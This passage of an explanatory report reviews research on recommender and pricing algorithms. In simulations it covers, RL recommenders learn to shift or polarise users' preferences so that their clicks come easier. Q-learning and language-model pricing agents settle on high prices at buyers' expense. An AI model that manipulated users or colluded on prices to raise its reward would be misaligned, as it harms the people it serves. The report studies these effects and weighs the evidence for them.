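Like most A/B tests, all these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they miss how parties and publishers adapt their posts to a ranker. In a hypothetical example, insults would make up 10% of posts if no platform promoted them. A ranker that promotes them leads people to write more, so they rise to 15% of all posts and 20% of the ranked feed. An experiment that gives a few users a chronological feed would measure a difference of 5 percentage points, although the ranker's full effect is 10. It misses the other half because the extra insults people write in response to the ranker also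 appear in chronological feeds. To measure the full effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities or countries.

Small experiments could also overstate the benefits of an alternative ranker. Writers might find new ways to exploit it once everyone used it, so a feed that works well for a few thousand people might work less well for a billion.

These experiments were also too short to establish what happens over years, since the longest lasted six months. Small changes in attitude could fade, as the changes in mood on X did, or build up as users follow more accounts that the ranker shows them.

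None of the experiments compared a ranker that maximises immediate engagement with an RL system that also counts later engagement. The difference matters because recommendations can change what people want to click on in the future. The first kind of ranker may change people's tastes as a side effect, but the RL system can increase its reward by shifting them in directions that lead to more clicks. So far, the evidence for this concern comes mainly from simulations.

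### Simulated recommenders that change their users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents a small model of political news recommendation. A recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. It has data on how often the user has clicked on each source but not on the user's opinions. The model includes five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources.

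In the simulation, recommendations change users' behaviour in one way. When left-wing users see a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists do not change. The researchers based this rule loosely on experiments in which exposure to opposing views had increased polarisation.

Suppose each opposing article multiplies the chance of a click on the user's own side by 1.2. (The multiplier is invented.) Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks now. It also raises the chance for each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.48, so the loss is recovered after four more articles. Four right-wing articles in a row raise the chance to the maximum. A recommender that already knew the user's politics could therefore expect

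4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks

compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 if it showed only left-wing articles. A bandit that ignored later effects would have no reason to show the right-wing articles once it had learned the user's tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. Its policy had three overlapping phases. It first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, even though they rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose tastes it could not change, what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in the training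 data.

A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then always used the one with the most clicks on average. Its random phase would also have polarised some users by chance. The result suggests that a company might lose little reward by avoiding deliberate polarisation, but also that Q-learning will not avoid it unless the reward discourages it.

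Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a less political model and tested a remedy. They represent a user's tastes as an arrow u pointing in some direction on a circle, and each item as another arrow x. The user's engagement is

r = uᵀx

which is higher the more closely the two arrows point the same way. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, usually but not always a favourite. Users also form expectations about what they will see next, and their tastes drift towards whatever will make those future selections more enjoyable.

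All users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by RL to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. Both pushed users' tastes towards the same region, but the RL recommender pushed them much more strongly.

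To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items against the user's tastes at the time, the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained penalised versions of both recommenders to maximise all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
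|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary RL earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted recommender, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would have seen a clear improvement. With the new reward, RL had the best total of the four, so planning ahead did harm only when the reward ignored changes in taste.

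The penalised system's engagement was 30% below that of ordinary RL, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower. That is a large loss for companies that launch changes for gains of one or two percent. The penalty also depends on a debatable standard. People's tastes change for good reasons, and a reward tied to their original tastes could discourage a recommender from introducing them to new genres such as jazz. Random recommendations only roughly approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender, since people don't use random feeds in practice.

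### Has a deployed recommender done this?

None of the field experiments described here shows a live recommender learning to change users' preferences to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. They simulated a setting in which an RL system could gain reward by manipulating users, and they noted that real settings may not offer this. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. Both simulations show that an RL system can find and use such an effect if it exists, but they don't show that a commercial system has done so.

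The X experiment comes closest, because its ranker caused a lasting change in whom people followed. But influence alone does not meet the stricter test proposed by Kasirzadeh and Evans, under which a recommender exploits its users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Nobody can observe that world for a live product. A platform could approximate it by training two recommenders on the same engagement reward, one for immediate engagement and one for engagement over months, and randomly assigning users to them. It would then survey the users and, for a while, show both groups the same feed. If the tastes of the long-term recommender's users had changed more, and in a direction that made their clicks easier to get, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

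The time horizon may limit the danger in current products. The YouTube recommender that learned from rewards over 4 to 10 hours could gain little from a change in taste that took weeks to increase viewing, although it could still gain from a change of mood within an evening. A longer horizon would let the reward cover later effects, but it would also let the system gain from slower changes in what people want.

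Companies could try to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before launching it. Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users, training a model on logs of what the users saw and chose. The model ranked ordinary and penalised RL in the right order but overestimated ordinary RL's combined score, predicting 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, which is much harder to check with real people.

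## Simulated markets in which pricing algorithms learn high prices

Researchers have also simulated markets in which competing sellers let learning algorithms set their prices. Each algorithm's reward is its own seller's profit, unlike the shared reward that Alibaba gave its advertising bidders. In many simulations the algorithms settle on prices above the competitive level, even though they do not communicate and nobody instructs them to cooperate. One explanation is that they learn to expect retaliation. Undercutting a rival wins customers at first, but both sellers earn less if the rival then cuts its price too. Other explanations are that sellers misjudge demand or stop testing lower prices.

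### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the experiment that much later work copies. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period both choose a price at the same time, and seller 1's share of potential buyers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

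Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents people who buy nothing. μ, set to 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. More buyers switch to the cheaper product when μ is smaller. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

If each seller chose its best response to the other's current price, both would end up charging about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The algorithms could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

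Both algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of long-run profit. The situation, or state, is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 estimates. After charging price p in state s, earning profit π and arriving in state s′, the algorithm updates a single estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

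The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the new result moves the old estimate. The discount factor δ, 0.95, sets how much later profits count. The maximum is the highest estimate for any price p′ in the new state. Suppose the old estimate is 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the highest estimate in the new state is 6.2. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03.

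At first the algorithms choose prices at random. The chance of a random choice falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and to about 2% after a million. When an algorithm doesn't choose at random, it charges the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues stopped a simulation once neither algorithm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

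Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller, πN is the competitive profit and πM is the monopoly profit. The demand formula gives these values:

| Price charged by both sellers | Profit per seller | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.2229 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.3230 | 0.1001 / 0.1146 = 0.87 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.3375 | 1 |

A price of 1.78 is only about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it brings in 87% of the extra profit because profit changes little near its maximum. The average share of this extra profit that the algorithms earned (Δ) was 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

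### What happens after a forced price cut

The algorithms might charge high prices because they have learned to collude or because they have failed to find a more profitable price. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let both algorithms follow their learned policies.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.60. By the demand formula, its profit rises from 0.323 to 0.355, while its rival's falls to 0.225. In the simulations, the rival typically responded to a cut from 1.78 by charging about 1.54. If both charge that in the next period, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before the cut and outweighs the first seller's gain of 0.032. Prices usually took five to seven periods to recover, and the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

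Two further tests supported the idea that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, making later profits count for much less, Δ fell to 16%, and rounding prices to the nearest available one could alone produce a Δ of up to 12%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a cut, also made only modest gains. A wider reward helped YouTube's viewers, but in this market, giving more weight to later profits leads to higher prices for buyers.

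Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give reasons to doubt the punishment explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and reproduced the fall and recovery in prices. They then turned learning off and forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from all 225 states, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

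Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each rival, holding the rival's policy fixed. A single-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the best plan would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The rival's policy generally made simple undercutting unprofitable, but the algorithms had stopped experimenting before they found the more profitable way to undercut.

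This evidence weakens the punishment explanation but does not rule it out. A policy that responds to any unexpected price, including a higher one, can still discourage price cuts. Calvano and colleagues also found that in about half of their main simulations, each algorithm was responding optimally to the other at their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this test covered only one-step changes. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the results. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though they did this for only five pairs. In each study, prices end up well above the competitive level.

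### Misleading experiments and untested prices

Simple learning algorithms can reach high prices even if they cannot punish rivals for undercutting them. Many pricing systems estimate how a seller's own price affects its sales and ignore rivals' prices. If two such sellers happen to raise and lower their prices together while experimenting, each underestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more.

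A market that Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, use in their simulations shows how large the error can be. Each seller's demand is

2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price)

and production costs nothing. A seller that raises its price by 1 while its rival's stays the same loses one unit of sales. If both prices rise by 1, it loses only 0.6. A seller that always sees the two prices move together will therefore estimate its demand as 2.5 − 0.6p and charge 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08. That is exactly the price that maximises the sellers' joint revenue. The competitive price is 1.56.

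Perfectly matched experiments are an extreme case. Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that experimented independently, and less over time. Some runs ended near the competitive price and others near the collusive one. They prove that prices become competitive if the sellers keep experimenting enough. They also find that a seller earns more if it takes its rival's price into account, which gives sellers a reason to abandon the simpler method. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), however, identifies conditions under which sellers that ignore rivals systematically reach high prices, even if their algorithms are not exactly synchronised.

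An algorithm can also rely on an outdated estimate of what a price would earn. Suppose a learner without memory in Calvano's market charges 1.60 while its rival charges 1.47, and earns 0.21. The rival later moves to 1.78. Charging 1.60 would now earn 0.355, more than the 0.323 from matching the rival. But Q-learning updates the estimate only for the price just charged, so the estimate for 1.60 stays too low. If the learner has almost stopped experimenting, it may never correct that estimate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted learners reached competitive prices when they updated their estimates for every price they could have charged.

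*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly separates algorithms that learn strategies such as tit-for-tat from those whose statistical mistakes raise prices. Buyers pay too much in both cases. In an early draft of their paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) argued that the problem would presumably fade as AI improved if high prices came from a failure to learn, but would probably get worse if the algorithms were learning to collude.

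### Faster learners, more sellers and different algorithms

The algorithms in the original experiment learned far too slowly for it to be a realistic model of a shop. At one typical setting, they needed 850,000 periods on average. That would be 97 years if prices changed every hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut the learning time to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly prices. The method, soft actor-critic, trains one neural network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them. Each result also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning changes one table entry at a time. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. This test may miss longer plans that would be profitable, as a similar test did for most of Lopes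 de Moraes and De Losso's pairs. Frick's market also keeps costs and demand constant, which is a strong assumption over six years.

Sellers could train their algorithms in private before using them, but what the algorithms learn may not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test with learning turned off. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and did not recover.

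More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, but not impossible. Average Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random.

Apparently minor settings can change the results. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of available prices from 15 to 100 without changing the amount of training, their price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ of 70% with 100 prices. The two studies use different measures, but this explains only part of the disagreement, because under the demand formula a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a Δ of about 37%. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews other work in which collusion broke down when algorithms experimented mostly with low prices, but its own results suggest that differences in sellers' pricing technology can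 increase collusion.

Most of these simulations use identical algorithms, while real competitors may buy software from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixed markets with cheap language models from four companies. Each model received the prices from the last 20 periods, its own short notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The study tests whether sellers with different software can keep prices high, but it does not test reinforcement learning, because nobody trained the models on the game. Every market had four sellers, and Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

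| Models setting prices | Average Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixing different models in a market did not reliably lower prices. Average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one of each model came close to the competitive price, but Gemini, which always opened at 3.00, seemed to raise the other models' prices. Most comparisons between particular mixtures are too uncertain to rely on, and larger models might behave differently.

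The GPT markets also show that Δ, read without the price, can make very high prices look like fierce competition. Their average price was above the monopoly level, but Δ was negative because so many buyers left. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their price at 3.00. By the demand formula, each then earned 0.034, compared with a competitive profit of 0.0815 and a monopoly profit of 0.2011, which gives a Δ of −0.40.

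### When people can decline the algorithm

Firms also choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this choice in a laboratory with 300 participants. Pairs of participants played five games of unpredictable length as competing sellers. In each round they chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was no higher than 4.

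One group set prices without help. Another could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and a third could accept or override the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm had learned through Q-learning to charge 4, to drop to 1 if the other seller deviated, and to return to 4 after both had charged 1. Undercutting it earned less than matching its price. Two rounds at a shared price of 4 earn 240, while a cut to 3 earns 180 in the first round and 30 in the second if both then charge 1, for a total of 210.

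| Group | Average market price, first game | Average market price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, but adoption fell over time. When both sellers delegated fully, they always charged 4, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of the markets with full delegation. In other markets, people undercut the algorithm or overrode its advice, which triggered punishments.

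Simulations in which every seller uses an algorithm may therefore exaggerate the danger. But by the fifth game the participants without an algorithm had become good at keeping prices high, so the algorithm was compared with an unusually collusive group. Managers who see years of profit figures might also learn to leave the software alone.

### A reward that suits the seller

A seller whose algorithm has settled on a high price usually has no reason of its own to correct the reward, unlike the companies in most of the commercial cases so far. In Calvano's market, each seller earns 45% more at a price of 1.78 than at the competitive price. This would look like a success in an A/B test that tracked profit, and no guardrail metric would show a problem unless the company had chosen to measure buyers' losses.

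Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Of every 100 potential buyers, 94 buy something at the competitive price and 83 at a price of 1.78. By the standard formula, consumer surplus (the value that buyers get beyond what they pay) falls by 0.275 per potential buyer, while the two sellers together gain 0.200. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is purely a failure of social alignment.

Some of the mechanisms leave a fault that a seller would want to fix. If an algorithm has overlooked a profitable price cut, or has misjudged demand by ignoring its rival, better learning could raise that seller's profit and lower prices for buyers. But sellers may not always want better learning. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which two algorithms always reach the competitive price eventually and each firm chooses how fast its own algorithm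 learns. In some markets, one seller's move towards low prices makes its rival move faster too, so a firm can earn more by slowing its algorithm down. In one example, the rival's learning rate was 1 and the firm's most profitable rate was about 0.91, even though it could have chosen any higher rate.

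## Pricing algorithms in real markets

In a simulation, researchers choose each algorithm's reward and can force a price cut to see how rivals respond. In real markets, they usually see only the prices and often cannot tell which sellers use an algorithm. Some studies have found higher prices or profit margins after sellers adopted pricing software, while others have found lower ones. Regulators have taken several companies to court. Where prices rose, the cause may have been learning algorithms, shared data or simple rules.

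### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

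No public record shows which stations use such software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), describes the method in detail. For each of 16,027 stations, the researchers tracked how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They used a statistical test to find the week in which each measure changed most sharply. If at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other, they labelled the station an adopter. They found 3,323 such stations, and more than half of the changes came in the spring or summer of 2017.

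Comparing adopters directly with other stations could be misleading because each station chose whether to adopt. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, and an ordinary regression showed almost no effect of adoption on margins. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by training staff or subsidising equipment, and is unlikely to base these decisions on conditions at one station.

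When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. The paper's estimates imply that its margin also rose by about 0.052 cents per litre. If the brand affected margins only through adoption, the effect of adopting was

0.052 / 0.065 = 0.8 cents per litre

or roughly 9% of the average margin. The effect depended on the local market:

| Stations in the postcode | Change in average margin |
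|---|---|
| One, which adopted | +0.3 cents (not significant) |
| More than one (effect on a station that adopted) | +0.9 cents |
| Two, one of which adopted | No significant change |
| Two, both of which adopted | +3.2 cents (38%) |

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting would be unprofitable. The delay and the price matching both resemble the behavior seen in the simulations.

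### Doubts about inferred adoption

The instrument helps to rule out purely local causes. If two stations ended a price war, both might change their pricing habits and earn more, but this would not affect their brands' stations elsewhere. The instrument is less useful for ruling out a change across a whole brand. If headquarters told all its stations to change prices more often and stop undercutting, many of them would look like adopters at the same time, and their margins might rise, even if none had installed new software.

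The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each station the adoption share of a randomly chosen brand, so a national trend does not explain it. They also used local broadband quality as the instrument, because the software usually runs in the cloud, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates. This second check is more reassuring because headquarters does not control local internet speeds. However, the broadband data were too coarse to test the most important result, the one for pairs of stations.

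That result also depends on few markets. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only about 100 ended up with two apparent adopters. Most adoption seems to have happened in 2017, and the data end in December 2018. If margins took a year to rise, the data cover only a few months of higher margins in many of these markets.

The estimates have changed as the method developed, though the pattern across markets has stayed the same. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose by 28% where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the final version, which uses four signs of adoption, including responses to oil prices and the weather. It labels about 20% of stations as adopters and estimates that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them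 adopted.

It is also unclear which software the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available to stations since the summer. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. The published description of a2i's algorithm does not mention experimenting with prices, which an RL system would do.

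Some pricing rules raise prices without any learning. In 2015 Shell began promising its German loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and earlier studies found that average petrol prices quickly rose. Assad and colleagues got the same results when they excluded Shell stations and their direct competitors, so this rule does not explain their findings. It still shows that prices can stay high when rivals automatically match price cuts.

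### Swedish stations that had to disclose their algorithms

The Swedish Competition Authority could order fuel companies to disclose which algorithm each station used and when, so it did not need to infer adoption. In *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, Friberg (2024) analysed the answers for the authority, together with prices from January 2021 to August 2023.

Only eight stations, all in one chain, used AI pricing during the study, and three of them stopped before it ended. Under AI pricing, the average number of price changes per month rose from 33 to 286, and the median price increase shrank from 0.29 kronor to 0.01. Their margins fell by 0.11 kronor per litre compared with other stations in the chain. Friberg (2025) adds in *Pricing Algorithms* that the AI stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

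This is consistent with the German study, which found that margins rose only where all the local rivals adopted pricing algorithms, and only after about a year. Four of the eight Swedish stations started using AI in December 2022, less than nine months before the data end, and no rival chain was using it.

Simple rules were much more common in Sweden. Three of the four large chains used rule-based tools from outside vendors, two of them from the same vendor. In markets with two stations, these tools responded to price cuts faster than people did. The German researchers looked for faster reactions and more frequent price changes, so some of their apparent adopters may have installed a fixed rule instead of a learning algorithm.

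### Repricing tools on Amazon

Many independent sellers on Amazon use *repricing tools*, programs that change prices automatically when a competitor's price changes. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%.

To avoid such price wars, the companies that make these tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers use tools that follow hand-written rules and don't learn. Each tool undercuts the other by 10 cents but never goes below $20, so both prices soon fall to about $20. If one tool also has a rule that raises its price to $26 whenever it reaches the minimum, the other tool's unchanged rule will raise its price to $25.90, and the undercutting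 will start again. If prices fall at a steady pace, they will average about $23.

Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If prices had first fallen by 9.67%, this rise would bring them almost back to their original level. But Musolff's model suggests that prices could rise much further if more sellers adopted resetting, because the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price. Such cycles were still relatively rare in the data.

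Normann and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27% of repricing companies reported that their algorithms were self-learning. This figure relies on the companies' own descriptions and does not show how many sellers use these algorithms or what reward the algorithms maximise.

Learning algorithms could also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising bids. The algorithms can learn to bid less for advertising, which cuts the sellers' costs and can lead to lower prices when shoppers find it hard to search for alternatives. Amazon data fit this prediction, since heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices, relative to other products, where searching was harder. This correlation does not show that the sellers' algorithms had learned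 to bid less.

### Sellers that change prices at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion. In a letter to the UK competition regulator, MacKay and Brown report that among five large US online retailers, some updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less. A slow retailer that expects a fast rival to undercut it has less to gain from a low price, so this undercutting can raise prices even though it looks competitive.

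The market in Wu and Zeevi's simulations, where the competitive price is 1.56, can illustrate this. Suppose that seller B's algorithm always responds to seller A's price with the most profitable price for B:

B's price = 1.25 + 0.2 × (A's price)

If A takes B's response into account, its most profitable price is 1.63, and B then charges 1.58. B, the faster seller, charges less and earns more. In this example, the prices are only 4% and 1% above the competitive level, but these increases require no punishment, experiments or agreement.

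### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private lease data and that its software used the data to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive who was asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville and replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". The remark shows what the executive believed, but a company that sells pricing software has a reason to credit it with higher rents.

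Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim matched landlords' adoption of pricing software to apartment data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other buildings, as better forecasting would predict. But rents were also higher in areas where more landlords used the software, and the pattern fitted a model of coordination better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. In a 2024 paper, they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at an average of $70 a month in December 2024. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination.

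In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. It would stop the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would allow training on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

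No one disputes that the software recommended rents and that competing landlords supplied data to it. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether this amounted to illegal coordination. Neither side's case required the software to have learned to collude through trial and reward. The proposed terms mostly concern the software's input data and the features people designed.

### Amazon's "Project Nessie"

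The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the case concerns a pricing tool called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted for which products other online shops would match an Amazon price increase. According to the complaint, the tool then raised the prices of those products and kept them high when the shops followed, earning Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon reportedly paused the tool in 2019.

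Amazon agrees that Nessie existed but says the FTC has mischaracterised it. Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, did not work as intended, and was scrapped years ago. No court has yet decided between these accounts. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to delay the FTC trial, which is scheduled to start in late March 2027.

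The tool the FTC describes combines a forecast with a rule, which is closer to the resetting strategies of Amazon's independent sellers than to Q-learning. If the allegation is right, Amazon staff deliberately used rivals' automatic price matching to raise prices. The tool would then have served Amazon's aims at customers' expense, which is a failure of social alignment but not a misspecified reward from the company's point of view.

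In a newer case against Amazon, announced on 31 August, the FTC and 22 states are suing over an alleged scheme to secretly inflate prices in the company's search-advertising auctions (FTC, 2026). They later alleged that Amazon had raised some prices by as much as 250% to bring in $87 million worldwide, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. This too is an allegation of deliberate overcharging, and it does not depend on a learning system finding a flaw in its reward.

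### Instacart's price tests

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two other groups published a study of prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers checked the prices of the same goods from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart confirmed that some retailers were running price tests with its software but said that the tests were random and did not use shoppers' personal data. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

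The volunteers' findings show that shoppers saw different prices, but not how the software chose among them or what retailers did with the results. If the software assigned prices at random and a manager simply read a report of the results, no learning algorithm was involved. If the software automatically moved shoppers towards the most profitable price, it would be a bandit algorithm, and its reward might omit any loss of trust among customers who discovered the differences.

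### State laws

California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers tools that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the tool's recommendations. New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. A separate New York law requires many businesses to label prices with the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

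The Cato Institute (2026), which favours automated pricing, notes that media attention and regulatory proposals have largely focused on personalised prices. Labels may help shoppers who object to these prices, but they would not cover two shops that charge every customer the same high price without using personal data. The laws on shared tools would probably not cover two sellers whose separate algorithms learned to keep prices high without exchanging private data. Clark and Ershov write that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries, even if it raised prices.

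### Finding the cause of a price increase

Even when researchers can show that adopting software raised prices, they often cannot tell whether the software uses RL, a bandit, a demand forecast or a fixed rule. The German results most closely resemble learned collusion because of the delay and the way stations responded to price cuts. But staff gradually changing a tool's settings could also cause a delay, and a fixed rule can match a price cut.

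*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, analyses a market in which competitors use algorithms from the same developer. If the developer can use information about one client's demand to set another's prices, the clients' prices move together more closely. The model involves no learning by trial and reward, so closely linked prices are not enough to prove learned collusion.

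Competitors can also follow each other's prices without sharing a pricing tool. The Swedish Competition Authority (Konkurrensverket, 2024) reports that four companies sell about three-quarters of the country's petrol and diesel and closely follow each other's prices.

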